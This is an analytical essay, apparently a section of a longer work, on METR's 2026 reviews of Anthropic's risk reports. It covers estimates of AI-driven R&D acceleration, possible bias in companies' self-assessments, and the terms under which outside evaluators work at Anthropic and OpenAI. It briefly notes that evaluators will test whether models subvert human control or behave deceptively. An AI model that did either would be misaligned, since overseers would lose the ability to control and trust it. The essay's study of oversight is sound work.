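In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion but not with the argument. Anthropic's evidence included a staff survey, which METR criticized for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report. Later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, persuaded it.

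Anthropic's next report, in August, rated this risk as low. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company was noticeably less sure than before because its models had reached the top of its best tests. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports Anthropic's public claim that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI.

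METR also read a private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below 2, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

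METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, concluded that the August report had understated the acceleration. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

On the same day, METR published its own estimate in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal test scores, computing use and staffing data, and interviewed about 15 employees. The work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

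Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. The table shows how much the result depends on the method.

| METR's estimate | Rate of improvement compared with the earlier period |
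|---|---|
| Main analysis of the index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Alternative ways of analyzing the tests | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. It could rule out faster growth in computing power as the explanation, but was much less certain about AI's share.

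Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much. Five days after METR's reports, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock offering that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts acceleration that the company observes or expects. Anthropic said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

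That statement does not go as far as accepting METR's criticism of the August report. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, which discusses the August report, predicted that a developer whose model crossed a threshold in a seemingly harmless way would change the threshold or find a way to ignore it, but Anthropic declared that it had met the "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

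### Interest, method or access to information

The two estimates differ partly because they use different baselines. Anthropic compared the speed of its research with what it would be without AI, while METR compared the current rate of improvement with an earlier one. Suppose the rate rose from 1 to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that extra help the rate would be 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The full effect of AI is probably larger, because researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period. Even so, Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" and METR's "about twice" could both be true.

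The dates differ too. The August report covered models from July, and METR had data until late October. If AI's contribution was growing, the later estimate should be higher.

People outside Anthropic could not have reached METR's estimate because they lacked the necessary access. Mowshowitz notes that adding unreleased models to the analysis raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, which Anthropic had published with an earlier model, to 1.9. But a lack of access cannot explain what Anthropic wrote in August, because the company had all of its own data.

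Differences in method or access also cannot fully explain why Anthropic told METR that it might have exceeded a factor of 2 but gave the public only the lower estimate, because the same company wrote both versions from the same evidence. Some of the private material may have been confidential, but a sentence acknowledging doubt would have revealed little to competitors. Self-interest is a plausible explanation, since admitting a possible doubling would have drawn more attention to the safety threshold. Anthropic may also have simply shortened the passage and kept its best estimate, which was below 2.

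Only some of Anthropic's interests favored a low figure. The company was preparing for what could be the largest stock offering in history, and research that was speeding up might well impress investors. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly named AI's growing role in building new AI as his first concern and urged the industry to slow down. He would have been unlikely to do so if the company were determined to hide the acceleration.

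The February mistake also favored the company, because counting a missing answer as a "no" made the models look less capable. But even if mistakes were equally likely to go either way, a single mistake would favor the company half the time. Reviewers looking for overconfidence are also more likely to notice mistakes of this kind. To make a convincing case for bias, someone who did not know which direction suited the company would need to count many errors in both directions.

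METR is independent, but its estimate could still be wrong. Its reputation depends partly on finding what companies miss, which could bias it toward a dramatic result. However, Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, so the result was not simply what they had hoped or assumed.

The range of METR's estimates is a better reason for concern about self-assessment than the gap between 1.97 and 2. Brinsa reports that the alternative analyses put the acceleration anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that METR considered most of them about equally consistent with the data. A company could choose whichever method suited it without inventing data or consciously lying, much as the participants in the pay and lawsuit experiments did.

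Researchers could test how much people's roles affect their wording by randomly assigning them to summarize the same evidence for the developer, an outside evaluator or nobody. Developers could also limit their own discretion by choosing the formula for a threshold, and what they will say if a result falls above or below it, before they see the results.

### The terms for outside evaluators

Companies that invite outside reviewers still decide much of what those reviewers can see and publish. Until recently, Anthropic could stop METR from publishing at all. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked under such terms for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They reported that Anthropic made no redactions and that its feedback did not change any of their conclusions.

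A veto over publication can distort the public record even if every published review is honest. Suppose 60 of 100 reviews are favorable and companies block half of the other 40. The public then sees 80 reviews, of which 75% are favorable.

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the six evaluators can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic cannot veto their risk analysis. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the company can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

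A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to subvert human control. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine OpenAI's own tests for behavior such as deception. The fourth organization is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms Transluce published in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

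| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | METR's donors; Anthropic provides AI use, equipment and workspace | OpenAI pays no fee but covers computing, equipment and workspace |
| Who picks the evaluator | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI made the agreement and must approve each staff member |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team | A handful of models, selected tests and past records |
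| Limits on publication | Redaction of certain sensitive findings, but no veto | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Duration | Ongoing, by Anthropic's own commitment | Six weeks from early December, with a fuller assessment planned for 2027 |

Evaluators at OpenAI work under different terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work inside the company for four months and may publicly explain the limits on its work. OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication. If Transluce disagrees with a redaction, it can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the foundation that oversees the company. The committee will receive the complete findings, but it is part of OpenAI's governance, so it is not fully disinterested.

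These arrangements give OpenAI's outside evaluators less freedom than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, when he pledged to give them the same level of access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the pilot much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access is not comparable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise.

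The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most important difference. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration depended partly on unreleased models. If Transluce learned something similar at OpenAI, it could tell the safety committee but not the public, so the public would hear least about the models in which a problem could be found earliest.

Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its broad conclusions about Anthropic and say where the redactions affected its findings, but it acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check.

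Anthropic's reason for the redactions may be sincere and even correct, since helping competitors speed up could increase the risks. But Anthropic also gains commercially from secrecy, and outsiders cannot check whether each redaction was necessary. A regulator or another disinterested body could read the full evidence and decide what to redact. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which the US Congress would subpoena Anthropic for the complete report.

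Both companies still control whether the work continues. Anthropic made its commitment unilaterally. A month before Anthropic announced the arrangement, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that the company could revoke any authority it gave METR. OpenAI decides whether to grant Transluce's requests for more access, and it can decline to renew a pilot. Both companies have joined a White House accord whose members promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Dropping outside evaluation would break that promise, but replacing a critical evaluator with a more agreeable one might not.

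### What insiders know

Company staff have an advantage over outsiders because they know how a model was built, which tests are unreliable and what a strange result might mean. METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain some of the numbers it received. Insiders can also respond faster. METR published its judgment of Anthropic's July 15 models almost four months later, whereas a company can stop a training run the day it finds a problem.

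Only the developer can delay a release or repair the model, so it should remain responsible for those decisions. Outside review might make staff less careful if they see the reviewers as the real safeguard. In the Frankfurt experiments, people made more selfish choices when another person shared responsibility for training an algorithm.

Insiders sometimes report things that make their company look bad. In its August report, Anthropic raised its estimates for two of four kinds of risk. One increase followed the discovery that its filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap that the company had overlooked for eleven months.

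Staff who know their company well may still misjudge their own progress. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered these polls very loose evidence. Even if each answer was accurate, the company's models would not necessarily improve 12 times faster, because an experiment that takes minutes to write may still have to wait for a long training run. Staff also disagreed about how much of the company's acceleration came from AI.

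### What outsiders add, and the ties they keep

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) argues that outside assessments can confirm a developer's claims and guard against blind spots. METR did both when it reviewed Anthropic's conclusions that the risks were low, agreeing with them but finding mistakes or omissions in the supporting arguments.

Outside evaluators are most useful if they can see more than a finished model. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a final test could not have caught a recent hacking incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some dangers also depend on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging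 Face, said that evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access.

Outside evaluators who work more closely with an AI company have more to lose by offending it. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but it says on its website that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it uses in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Losing this access could hurt METR, because an evaluator without access to the leading companies would struggle to do its job.

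Personal ties may also matter. SE Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties to a client would often have to step aside. An evaluator that doesn't depend on a company's money may still share its point of view, as with the flat-fee agents in the company-valuation experiments.

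SE Gyges concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic. The November reports suggest this goes too far, because METR publicly disputed a claim by the company that controlled its access. METR also kept its place at OpenAI, which announced its own agreement with METR eleven days later. This is only mildly reassuring, since OpenAI may not mind criticism of a competitor and had probably negotiated the agreement beforehand.

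The new arrangements adopt Gujarat's independent pay but not its random assignment. METR and Transluce do not depend on fees from the companies they assess, but the companies still choose them. Few evaluators are qualified, and METR already works with both companies, so random assignment would make little difference until more groups have the skills and security clearance to do the work.
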